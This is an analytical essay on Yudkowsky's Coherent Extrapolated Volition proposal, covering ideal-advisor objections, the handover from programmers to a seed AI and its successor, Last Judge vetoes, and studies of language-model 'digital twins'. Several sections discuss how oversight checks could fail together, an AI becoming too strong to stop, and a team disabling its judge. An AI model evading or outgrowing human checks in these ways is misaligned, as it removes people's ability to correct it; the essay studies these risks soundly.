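Philosophers have found reasons to doubt that even one person's extrapolated wishes would give the AI a clear answer. Since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, several have held that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of yourself would want for you. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, called this version an "Ideal Advisor". It has to give advice because what it wants for itself would be of little use to you. For example, if you plan to see a film, you want to look up the times, but a fully informed version of you already knows them.

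Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, considered four of his objections and asked which of them also threaten CEV:

- Your outlook changes over time, so you have many ideal versions, and they may give conflicting advice.
- You can judge some lives only by living them, but living one life can spoil your judgement of another. An advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but might then be unable to see each life as it had seemed from the inside.
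- Recovering those memories might drive the advisor mad.
- An advisor used to near-perfection might think your limited life not worth living and recommend death.

Judging lives is difficult because the order in which someone experiences them can change which one they prefer. Suppose Ana has to choose between a solitary life and a busy family life, and starts with no preference. A year of either life shifts her preference 30 points towards it if she has no leaning the other way, but only 10 points if she does. (The numbers are invented.) If she tries solitude first, she moves 30 points towards it and then 10 points back, so she ends up preferring solitude by 20. If she tries family life first, she ends up preferring that by 20. Both versions of Ana have lived both lives and know the same facts, yet they want opposite things. Ten such experiences could be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

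Rosati doubted that an advisor could stand outside such lives and compare them. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, she considered the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both fully, the advisor would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality left with which to prefer either. She also argued that you might not care what your advisor wanted. If you lack empathy, the wishes of an empathetic version of yourself may not matter to you. Norlin replied that Rosati had shown such an advisor to be hard to imagine, but not impossible, and that her arguments apply only if the advisor knows everything. They might not apply to a theory based on what you would want if you knew all you were capable of knowing.

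In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answered Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of their motives. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were does much the same. It gives the AI a reason to extrapolate an empathetic Fred only if Fred already wishes he had more empathy.

Yudkowsky answered Sobel in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He denied that the person who has lived a life is always its best judge. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he didn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. The AI should judge possible experiences by his present values, including how he now feels about acquiring new desires. He thought the advice to die came from the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An extrapolated volition that judged each outcome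 by itself would not see an ordinary life as a terrible loss.

The reply works for heroin because Yudkowsky already had a firm opinion about addiction. Ana has no opinion about which of her possible changes would be improvements and which would be corruptions, so she can't use her present values to choose between them. Yudkowsky conceded that he had moved Sobel's objection about judging lives into the problem of working out a volition without solving it.

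Muehlhauser and Williamson preferred a parliament in which the different versions of a person vote and trade. This avoids the amnesia and lets the versions reach a decision. Ana's parliament might settle on family life with a room of her own. They admitted that this approach doesn't clearly deal with the advice to die, that no member could compare every possible life, and that if most of a person's possible lives led to madness, those versions might outvote the rest. The compromise would also depend on the voting rules and on who got seats, which Ana's wishes don't determine.

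The answer may not have to be perfect. In *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger Gwern reconstructed Sobel's argument and found that it needs the premise that the advisor must never make a mistake. People judge lives imperfectly all the time. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly said that CEV is a way of finding out what people value with reasonable accuracy, and does not have to define it.

But there has to be something to approximate. A reader who commented on *Against utilitarianism* quoted an argument by the philosopher David Enoch about a watch. You keep its battery charged because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, improving the procedure for finding Ana's wish makes sense if she has a definite wish for it to find. If her wish is just whatever the procedure produces, no procedure can be more accurate than another.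 The philosophical debate remains open, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) offers a qualified defence of theories of this general kind.

The same question arises about agreement between people. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, asked whether idealised advisors could still rank the same alternatives differently, and what the moral facts would be if they did. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because many depend on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Two groups that want to harm each other have conflicting wishes, but people who wish both groups well want the same thing. These are good reasons to expect more agreement than there is now, but they don't show how much disagreement would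 remain.

The AI would not need people's wishes to agree completely. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" describes the parts of a volition that the AI should act on, and doesn't imply that the whole volition is coherent. Where a volition could develop in several ways, the AI should keep acceptable options open and let people decide. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings to them. It can even help someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, by letting them choose and making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

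Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from CEV, which would require agreement on only a few urgent matters. This makes his proposal much less vulnerable to Ana's problem. If both versions of Ana want to stay alive, the AI can protect her life without knowing which of them is right. It is harder for the AI to hold back when people disagree about something they share. If half of humanity wanted to leave the Moon untouched and half wanted to build on it, an AI that did nothing would let the builders go ahead.

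Yudkowsky was also prepared for the AI to find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. He allowed the programmers to try a few plausible definitions of "want", for instance by extrapolating further or changing the order of two steps, but not to keep trying until one worked. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the definition that passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden. If each faulty definition had a 10 per cent chance of passing inspection, at least one of twelve would pass about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^12).

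Greater intelligence would help the AI with the parts of this task that have answers. It could find the diamond, notice that Fred hates Steve, and discover unsuspected agreements. It could also predict both of Ana's possible futures in any amount of detail. But it couldn't discover which of them she really wants, because there is nothing more about her to know.

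## How would the work pass from the programmers to the seed AI and then to its successor?

In a popular summary of Yudkowsky's proposal, a seed AI first studies human nature and then produces the AI that humanity would want. His 2004 essay distinguishes the two AIs less clearly. It uses the phrase "seed AI" only once, in a remark about how programmers should behave. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky wrote of "choosing and teaching a generally intelligent AI" to extrapolate volition, because he thought it hopeless to write an ordinary program for the job.

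Yudkowsky almost certainly still had a seed AI in mind. He expected the system to improve and then rewrite itself, and when readers asked where it would get its power, he referred them to the 2002 paper that defines seed AI. The summary is less accurate about what the AI would study and produce. The AI would model the people who are alive now, which is a much larger job than learning human psychology in general. It might rewrite its own code rather than build a second machine. Its successor, meaning whatever replaces the initial dynamic, might not be an AI. The possibilities Yudkowsky lists include a legislative procedure and a constitution. If people's extrapolated volitions rejected the whole idea, the system could shut itself down and leave no successor.

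### The order of events

Yudkowsky gave no timetable, but remarks throughout the essay suggest this order:

1. The programmers build a generally intelligent AI and teach it to extrapolate volition. (Stated, though he says little about the lessons beyond a mention of training games.)
2. They write an initial dynamic and tinker with it for years. (Stated.)
3. The young AI improves the dynamic in obvious, straightforward ways. When its results become too uncertain, it stops or calls a programmer. (Stated.)
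4. The AI grows into a superintelligence. (Stated, but its place in the order is inferred.)
5. It models people, using readouts of their brains or something rougher, and works out how they would influence each other as they learned and matured. (Stated.)
6. It finds where their extrapolated wishes agree. (Stated.)
7. It asks what code humanity would want it to run. (Stated.)
8. The programmers, and perhaps a Last Judge, check the result and can stop the project. (The checks are stated, but their exact place is inferred.)
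9. The programmers give up their special role, and the AI rewrites or replaces itself. (Both events are stated, but their order is inferred.)

The position of step 4 matters because a weak AI could not carry out steps 5 to 7 for billions of people, but an AI strong enough to do so would be hard to stop if the teaching in step 1 had gone wrong. The position of step 8 matters too, because if the programmers lose their veto at step 9, they check only the first replacement. The successor might later replace itself, and nobody outside the system could then stop it.

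The sequence also contains a loop. The AI has to predict how people would develop, but once it acts, its actions will be among the strongest influences on how they actually develop. Yudkowsky was still working out what order to calculate these things in so that the prediction would not depend endlessly on itself.

His later account, on Arbital, says that even a phrase such as "know more" is too complicated to define directly in code. The programmers might start with a system that can learn goals, and use it to teach the AI to follow instructions as the speaker intends them. They could then instruct it to carry out CEV. Each layer would run on the one below, at least until the AI first rewrote itself. The programmers would have much less to write by hand, but a misunderstanding in a lower layer could distort everything above it.

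### Why the first version need not be perfect

Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers should try their best but don't have to get the initial dynamic exactly right. It has to work well enough to answer one very hard question: what procedure for extrapolating volition would people want? He then widened the question to what a Friendly AI's code should look like, and finally restated it as an instruction: "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." If the programmers have made a mistake that people would want corrected, the answer should correct it.

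He compared this with the growth of a seed AI, which needs enough intelligence to start improving its own intelligence. Similarly, an initial dynamic has to be good enough at working out people's wishes to find out how they would want those wishes worked out. In both cases, a better version is also better at finding the next improvement. He regarded the growth of a seed AI as a special case of the problem of writing an initial dynamic, presumably because both need a starting point that can choose its own replacement.

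An AI with a fixed utility function would normally resist being given a different one. But the seed AI's instruction calls for a replacement if people would want one, so the AI would be following the instruction by replacing the dynamic. The instruction has to remain intact each time the AI rewrites itself before the handover. After the handover, the successor keeps only as much of the instruction as people would want.

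An old method for finding square roots shows how a poor start can lead to a good result. For the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess x, replaces it with the average of x and 2/x, and repeats. A guess of 10 becomes 5.1, then roughly 2.75, 1.74 and 1.44, and after five rounds it is 1.4145, close to the correct answer of about 1.4142. The method can't start from 0, because 2/0 has no value, and Yudkowsky likewise said that one cannot "bootstrap from a vacuum". A guess of −1 leads to about −1.4142, which is also a square root of 2 and just as stable.

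Yudkowsky also thought that initial dynamics using different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each of which might be the best by its own standard. The AI could survey the possible starting points and endpoints, perhaps by predicting what humane philosophers would say about them, and see whether one clearly stood out. If none did, he would accept any of them, provided that people ended up somewhere good to live. He pointed out that events as minor as a bird singing outside the programmers' window could also change the distant future.

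Unlike the bird, programmers who define volition have a choice about their influence. Yudkowsky conceded that deciding to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision. His condition that the result be a good place to live also requires a standard for what counts as good, and that standard would differ with each endpoint.

The comparison between the initial dynamic and a seed AI is weakest when it comes to testing a new version. An AI that rewrites its memory search can time the result, and anyone can check 1.4142 as an approximation of the square root of 2 by squaring it. A new extrapolation procedure has no such test, because the main evidence that people would want it comes from the old procedure. If the initial dynamic lets its extrapolated people think for one year when they need fifty, they may well notice that they need longer, and the next version will give them more time. But if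 it makes them too deferential to authority, they may dismiss the idea of becoming less deferential because they assume the programmers knew best, and the error would then persist.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, gives a related example in which Dave, a possible result of extrapolating a man called Steve, approves of any extrapolation procedure that produces Dave. If the designers require the extrapolated person to approve of the procedure, they favour people like Dave. Steve could then end up with Dave as his representative even if he strongly objects. The post is mainly about judges, but the example applies equally to a dynamic that must be consistent with the wishes it extrapolates. Requiring consistency rules out some bad procedures, but it can't show that the remaining ones are good.

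### A first step or a permanent government?

Humanity could use CEV once to choose its future arrangements, or live under it. In a correction two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky said he meant CEV to be a first step.

He still thought it could make a good place to live. CEV would set a small number of background rules and leave people to run their own lives. The rules would work more like laws of nature than like legislation. One present rule is that people age, grow weaker and die, and he would have been glad to replace it. Everybody should be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time. But he didn't want the programmers to put any of this into the initial dynamic, because the rules were guesses, would give the programmers more code to get wrong, and might be hard to remove later. If people wanted such rules, a competent initial dynamic would find that out.

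Yudkowsky called his CEV essay obsolete because it confused the two uses. He went on defending CEV as a first step, although he warned that he might scrap it in 2005. An old LessWrong wiki entry is misleading when it reports that he considered CEV itself obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. The initial dynamic might generate the AI's utility function, as the entry says, but it might not, because people might prefer an arrangement without a powerful AI.

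If people did choose to live under CEV, Yudkowsky hoped it would give humanity time to grow up. He expected it to turn gradually into direct voting, without any special code. Once Fred knows which box holds the diamond, his decision and his volition are the same, and the AI can do as he asks. As people became wiser, this would be true of more and more of their decisions.

The successor might last much longer than the seed AI. Yudkowsky guessed that it would contain a bill of rights, which might permanently bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. He would not write one himself, but he accepted that humanity's volition might.

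Even a temporary arrangement would raise a problem of control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what would happen if a superintelligence held a limited role in government. One of its tests comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. Rost finds that a permanent gap in ability would make this test very hard to meet, and that the problem calls for new political theory rather than better institutions. By Pettit's standard, people need to be able to contest what the AI does. Yudkowsky said that under CEV humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god, because the AI would be acting on people's own volitions, but a correct prediction that Fred would eventually approve doesn't give him any control over the AI now.

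### Why everyone would start together

Yudkowsky rejected starting with a system that gave each person control of a separate share of the future, even though it might seem to avoid much of this. His reason was that people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back.

Before separating people, the programmers would have to decide what counts as an individual, what each individual may do, and what happens when two of them affect each other. If they forgot to say who may create new conscious beings, the omission would be permanent, because each person could change the rules within their own share but nobody could change the rules between shares. In a collective system, humanity's volition could fill the gap at the next rewrite, and could also decide then whether to give chimpanzees a vote.

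A libertarian reader objected that this arrangement would let a majority coerce people. Yudkowsky replied that the reader should be equally unwilling to impose libertarianism on humanity. He added that he would have favoured an individual system if that had been the one people could leave. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a system that allows coercion.

His argument shows that a collective system could release its members, but not that it would. An extrapolated majority that wanted to exclude a minority could do so at the first rewrite, and the minority might never get back in. Both starting points therefore risk permanent mistakes, whether from rules that the programmers of an individual system have to write before they understand the problem or from what the majority in a collective system might want.

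*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, an earlier post by the same critic who invented Dave, suggests a compromise. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it showed concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. A wish to see Steve suffer would fail both tests. The programmers would have to define which preferences are "about" Steve, which is easy for torture but harder for a law that affects everyone. They would also have to decide whether humanity's volition could repeal the rule. A hostile majority might remove the protection if it could be repealed, but making it permanent would create the kind of right Yudkowsky refused to write.

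### The checks before the handover

Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. The rule applied to moral principles and information as well as software. It also applied to the whole system as well as its parts, because parts that work separately may fail together. Before starting an AI that nobody could stop, the programmers should verify that it is significantly better than they are at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly.

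The programmers could partly test whether the AI is better than they are at finding design flaws by planting some. Suppose they prepare 100 designs with known flaws, and the AI finds the flaws in 95 while a second team of programmers finds them in 60. This would be good evidence that the AI is better at finding flaws that people can think of. It would be weaker evidence about flaws that no programmer has imagined, which are the ones the programmers would most need its help with.

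Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether the project would also need a Last Judge, who should be chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the simulated future and answer only 1 (proceed) or 0 (stop), because a judge who could ask for changes would be governing the future. Arbital says that no other information should reach the programmers if the judge answers 0, and suggests putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that a 0 would set off. Looking could itself be dangerous, since the simulated future might contain things that manipulate the mind of anyone who sees them.

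Yudkowsky would place a similar restriction on the programmers. They could refuse to build CEV, stop halfway, vote to dissolve the AI, or leave that choice to the Last Judge. But they could not adjust a running CEV to get a result they prefer, which he regarded as taking over the world. At some point they would make their last decision and start the AI irrevocably.

An off switch lets people steer the outcome if they use it often enough, because a team that rejects one outcome, redesigns the system and looks again is choosing among outcomes. Choosing one of n options takes log₂ n bits of information, so three attempts give the team about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and sixteen give it 4. Yudkowsky allowed three attempts and called anyone who needed more incompetent. For a second attempt, his suggestions included extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation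 of unusually nice people. Either would move the result further from what actual people want, so even one veto could change whose wishes the AI serves.

He also claimed that stopping would leave humanity no worse off. This is true only if nobody else is about to build a superintelligence, and he warns through much of his essay that somebody might be. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a sensible team whose judge keeps saying no. The team disables the judge and goes ahead because a rival is about to start an AI with a goal known to be terrible, and because it reasonably suspects that its own judge is malfunctioning.

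### Could a present-day person judge the outcome?

CEV is supposed to go beyond the moral views of the people who build it, so a judge who holds those views may reject the result because it does. Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Some would be horrified by the abolition of slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify us too. Arbital has a similar example, in which ancient Greeks look at their extrapolated future and find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, they may miss a fault that would cause the AI to turn their world into paperclips.

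The judge's value therefore depends on how different a failure looks from a success. Suppose that the extrapolation has a 90 per cent chance of working. The judge approves only 60 per cent of good futures, because the others look too strange, but rejects 95 per cent of failures as obvious as the paperclips. With these invented numbers, the possible results are:

| Extrapolation | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
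|---|---|---|
| Worked | 54% | 36% |
| Failed obviously | 0.5% | 9.5% |

If the judge approves, the chance of failure falls from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent (0.5/54.5). But nearly four in five vetoes (36 of every 45.5) would block good futures. A team that knew this would be strongly tempted to ignore a veto, especially if it had a rival.

The judge does much worse with subtle failures. If failed extrapolations produce futures that look no stranger than good ones, the judge will approve 60 per cent of both, and the chance of failure after approval will still be 10 per cent. In a hard case that Yudkowsky said might arise, the judge sees weeping parents whose infants the system has allowed to develop into something other than humans, and reads wise philosophical arguments for allowing it. He said that if he wrote down ten questions of this kind, he wouldn't answer them all correctly.

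The judge also could not look at everything. The future might contain trillions of lives, so the AI would have to select what to show. An AI that had misunderstood human values might not know which parts people would object to, and could leave them out without intending to deceive.

Rost argues that political theory has always assumed that those who govern are about as intelligent as the people they govern. People can delegate power to central banks and courts because they can judge the results and take the power back. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, they may even reasonably obey an authority whose reasoning they can't follow, if they can see that it has a good record. A Last Judge looks at a prediction only once, so there is no record to consult. Tests on smaller questions could supply part of a record, but only where people can check the answers.

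Rost also finds that normally independent checks start to fail together when the gap in ability is very large, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. This applies to Yudkowsky's checks too. Suppose the programmers' tests, the Last Judge and the team's final vote would each miss one failure in ten. If they miss failures independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same failures, because no present-day person could recognise them, one in ten gets through.

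An extrapolated judge might understand the outcome better. Arbital's plan works this way, since the people who vote on humanity's CEV are extrapolated versions of the project's contributors. But the judge then comes from the same kind of procedure it has to judge. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes what could go wrong if the designers were mistaken about what a human mind is. They try to extrapolate Steve but build something else from the details of his neurons. It is intelligent enough to see their mistake and the flaws in the AI's goal. But it knows it did not come from a human and feels it has no right to veto a human project, so it approves.

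A project could require approval from both kinds of judge. An ordinary person would probably catch the paperclips, and an extrapolated one might notice harms too subtle for anyone alive today. But the two judges would also veto more good futures, since either could reject one. A mistake in the extrapolation method could still pass if it also affected the extrapolated judge and produced a future the ordinary judge found acceptable.

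## Could the system predict what people would want?

Yudkowsky mostly assumed that a superintelligence could extrapolate people's wishes. When a reader asked how, he replied that the key was to turn the problem into "a question of simple fact", which "simple Bayesian intelligence" could then answer approximately. Bayesian intelligence is the ability to assign probabilities based on evidence and revise them as more comes in. He was therefore assuming that once the programmers had defined extrapolation precisely enough for an answer to exist, a sufficiently intelligent system could get close to it by reasoning from evidence about people, though an ordinary program could not.

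Some factual questions can't be answered. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, but no amount of intelligence could recover that number now, because the evidence is gone.

The assumption combines three claims. The first is that the AI can model people as they are today. The second is that it can predict how they would change under conditions nobody has experienced, such as knowing everything the AI knows. The third is that it can judge how reliable its predictions are. These abilities don't always go together. A close friend may be able to predict what you will order in a restaurant but not what you would believe after ten years in a monastery, and may still feel confident about both predictions.

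Yudkowsky allowed that machines might be unable to model people at all. If human judgement relied on "hidden superpowers of carbon atoms", the AI would find that it couldn't predict moral judgements, and the project would fail early and harmlessly. The AI could notice this failure by comparing its predictions with real judgements, but it would have more trouble noticing a mistake about people who have never existed.

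### Why rough models might be enough

Yudkowsky wrote about extrapolating individual minds in detail, but he later explained that this was the ideal he wanted the AI to approximate. The AI would need the wishes of a population, and many details about one person would only add uncertainty or have no counterpart in anyone else's wishes. If people wanted only emergency help, the AI could look for measures that were good enough across the range of likely wishes. He thought even "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might get some things right.

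In his example, the AI is 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing with some proposition. The AI has not identified which people would agree, and he thought it might not need to.

An AI could estimate a good deal about what billions of people would want from accurate models of a few thousand of them, chosen at random as in an opinion poll. If 80 per cent of a population agrees with something, a random sample of about 2,650 people will give a figure within two percentage points of the truth 99 times in 100, and the size of the population hardly matters.

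Its models would contain errors, however, and only some errors cancel. Suppose that the AI predicts how strongly each person would support a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is typically wrong by 30 points. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the typical error in the average of n people is 30/√n. Suppose that the AI also overestimates everybody's support by five points:

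| People modelled | Error left by independent mistakes (points) | Error left by the shared bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 8 billion | 0.0003 | 5 |

If the true average is 75, the AI will report 80. An AI that considered only its independent errors would be practically certain of 80, and a range of 78 to 82 would exclude the true average.

With yes-or-no questions, even independent mistakes can bias the result. Suppose that 80 people in 100 would agree, and that the AI classifies 70 per cent of each group correctly. It counts 56 of the 80 who agree and, by mistake, 6 of the 20 who don't, so it reports 62 per cent. It could work back from 62 to 80 if it knew its error rate, but to learn that rate, it has to check some predictions against what people really think.

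### Predicting people who can be asked

Researchers have been making such checks with language models. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and told it to answer new questions as that person would.

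On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the model correctly predicted participants' answers 69 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81 per cent of their answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's best-known result, that the model was 85 per cent as accurate at predicting participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them.

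A model that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on the same measure, so most of the accuracy didn't come from the interview. The 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83 per cent for interviews and 74 per cent for demographics, which narrows the gap from 14 points to 9.

The models also took part in five social science experiments. They showed the same four effects as the human participants and, like them, did not show the fifth. But they exaggerated every effect. In one experiment, people's responses shifted by 0.33 standard deviations and the models' by 2.97. An AI extrapolating volition would have to weigh how strongly people want things, so an error of that size could matter as much as getting the direction wrong. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, which the researchers wrote for Stanford HAI, says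 that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

A more demanding test used "digital twins", models of particular people built from records of their answers. More than 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions for a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, or 87.7 per cent of the human test-retest benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects.

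For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked their twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from news sharing to the use of algorithms in hiring. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833.

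| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They did help the twins predict which people would give higher answers than others, but only weakly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also warns, based on tests with personality questionnaires, that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has captured the individual.

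The twins also got the averages wrong, which matters because Yudkowsky could reply that he never needed to predict individuals. On a typical outcome, their average answer was 0.352 standard deviations from the human average, about as far off as a poll of ten random people would be. Each study had about 700 participants on average, so independent errors of one standard deviation each would have left a gap of only about 0.04 standard deviations. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from errors the twins shared.

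Some of these errors had a clear direction. Twins were more inclined than their human counterparts to think people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were also more accepting of algorithmic hiring and less bothered by targeted advertising. An AI with biases like the last two would probably overestimate how willing people are to put an AI in charge.

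Peng and colleagues repeated the test with other models, including the more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but an adjusted version of the original model, GPT-4.1, did best overall, with a correlation of 0.232. These models are all far below superintelligence, so the results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They do show that a system can be very good at other intellectual work and still be poor at this task.

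### Where prediction works better

Averages over whole experiments have been easier to predict. In the largest such test described in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative American samples. The paper reports that GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in average effects, after adjusting for measurement error. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a population can be more predictable than its members.

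Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found a similar difference between predicting groups and predicting individuals. They built simulated respondents from people's backgrounds and survey answers up to the end of 2022, then compared the simulated answers with those the same people gave later. Using the survey histories brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one, especially on subjects tied to stable traits and values, but predictions for individuals remained limited. The simulations also failed to reproduce how a person's answers to different questions are related. An AI would need to know this to work out which compromises people would accept.

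Training on human behaviour may also improve predictions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments. The data contained over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, a result that even the critical paper *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that Centaur also did better on some tasks that were not in its training data.

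Critics doubt that this success extends very far. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur matched human responses better than specialised models did in tests of memory for digits, at the lengths its makers tested. But it can also recall lists of 64 digits perfectly, which people can't, and when it fails it loses the whole list. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered Centaur's instructions to find out whether it understood its tasks or exploited statistical cues. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they concluded that it had probably overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of its data that don't hold elsewhere. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, though the researchers thought their own formatting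 might be partly to blame.

The digit test shows that a model can match people closely under familiar conditions and stop resembling them under unfamiliar ones. Extrapolation takes place almost entirely under unfamiliar conditions. Even recent successes tend to be narrow. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that predicted what people would pay, and it worked for new people and new products. The paper claims no more than that because the system was tested only on pricing.

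### Making people too alike

A model can predict the average answer correctly but not how much people agree. Peng's twins gave less varied answers than the humans did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to those of the person they represented.

Suppose that people's support for a proposal follows a bell curve with an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that everyone above 50 would accept it. Then 69 per cent of people would accept. An AI that gets the average exactly right but estimates the standard deviation as 10 will predict 84 per cent, overstating agreement by 15 points because it assumes people are more alike than they are. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI is meant to act where wishes agree, so this error would lead it to act when it should hold back.

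The error also affects some people more than others. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites research in which simulated populations had "flattened" identity groups, whose members sounded too much alike. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a finding that models exaggerate stereotypes. In another study it covers, researchers tried to reproduce the American Community Survey with 39 models and found very low accuracy for certain racial and income groups, depending on the model. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

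Models given Park's two-hour interviews showed smaller differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than models given only demographic descriptions. A superintelligence might have far better information than those interviews provided. But an uncontacted tribe leaves almost no written record, and an AI that filled the gaps with its idea of a typical human would attribute other people's wishes to the tribe.

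### No answer to check against

All these studies could find the models' mistakes because real people had answered the same questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists the methods researchers use to validate simulations, such as comparing averages, correlating individual answers and matching the effects of experiments. All of these methods require human data. No such data exist for an extrapolated volition, because nobody has known everything the AI knows or grown up for an extra fifty years under the conditions in Yudkowsky's definition.

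The AI has to predict what people would want if they knew more, which is hypothetical, so waiting fifty years to see what they want wouldn't provide the answer. According to Arbital, people left alone for a thousand years might accidentally put themselves in a state of bliss while trying to modify their own brains. Even a perfect forecast of their opinions would then be useless as a guide to what they would want with more knowledge.

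Two models could make the same predictions about everything people think today but completely different predictions about their extrapolated volition. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve. One model might predict that Fred would lose his hatred after years of reflection, and the other that he would find better excuses for it. Data about Fred's present opinions can't show which prediction is right, though data about other people who have reflected on their hatreds might help.

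One fault of Peng's twins would be especially hard to notice in an extrapolation. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to know facts that the real people didn't, and they behaved more rationally. This counted as an error in the study, but programmers extrapolating Fred's values would expect him to become better informed and more rational, so they might not realise that the AI had presented its own opinions as Fred's.

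Researchers can test small steps towards extrapolation. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and a few days to discuss it, and survey them again. Researchers could show an AI only the first set of answers and have it predict the second. This would test modest versions of "knew more" and "had grown up farther together".

Overall accuracy could be a misleading score. If 200 of 1,000 people change their minds after deliberating, a model that predicts no change for anyone will be right about 80 per cent of them, even though it has learned nothing about the effect of deliberation. A useful test would measure whether the AI could identify the 200 and predict which way their views would shift.

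GPT-4's predictions of 70 experiments are a related test, because the experiments measured how people respond when researchers change something. But most experiments last minutes, and a model may have read about similar ones. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. The new version is the better guide to how well a model would predict people's responses in unfamiliar conditions.

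Correctly predicting how a weekend of discussion would change what people want would not establish that the AI could predict fifty years of change. A failed prediction would be more informative, because if the AI can't foresee the effect of a few days' discussion, there is little reason to trust its predictions about decades.

The programmers could check the AI's confidence in the same way. If it is well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 predictions it makes with 99 per cent confidence will be true. Confirming this takes many predictions, because an AI that was right only 95 per cent of the time would still have about a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 tests without a mistake (0.95^20). With several hundred short-term predictions, the programmers could measure its calibration quite well. They would have no results for the long-term extrapolation, and would have to hope that the calibration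 carried over.

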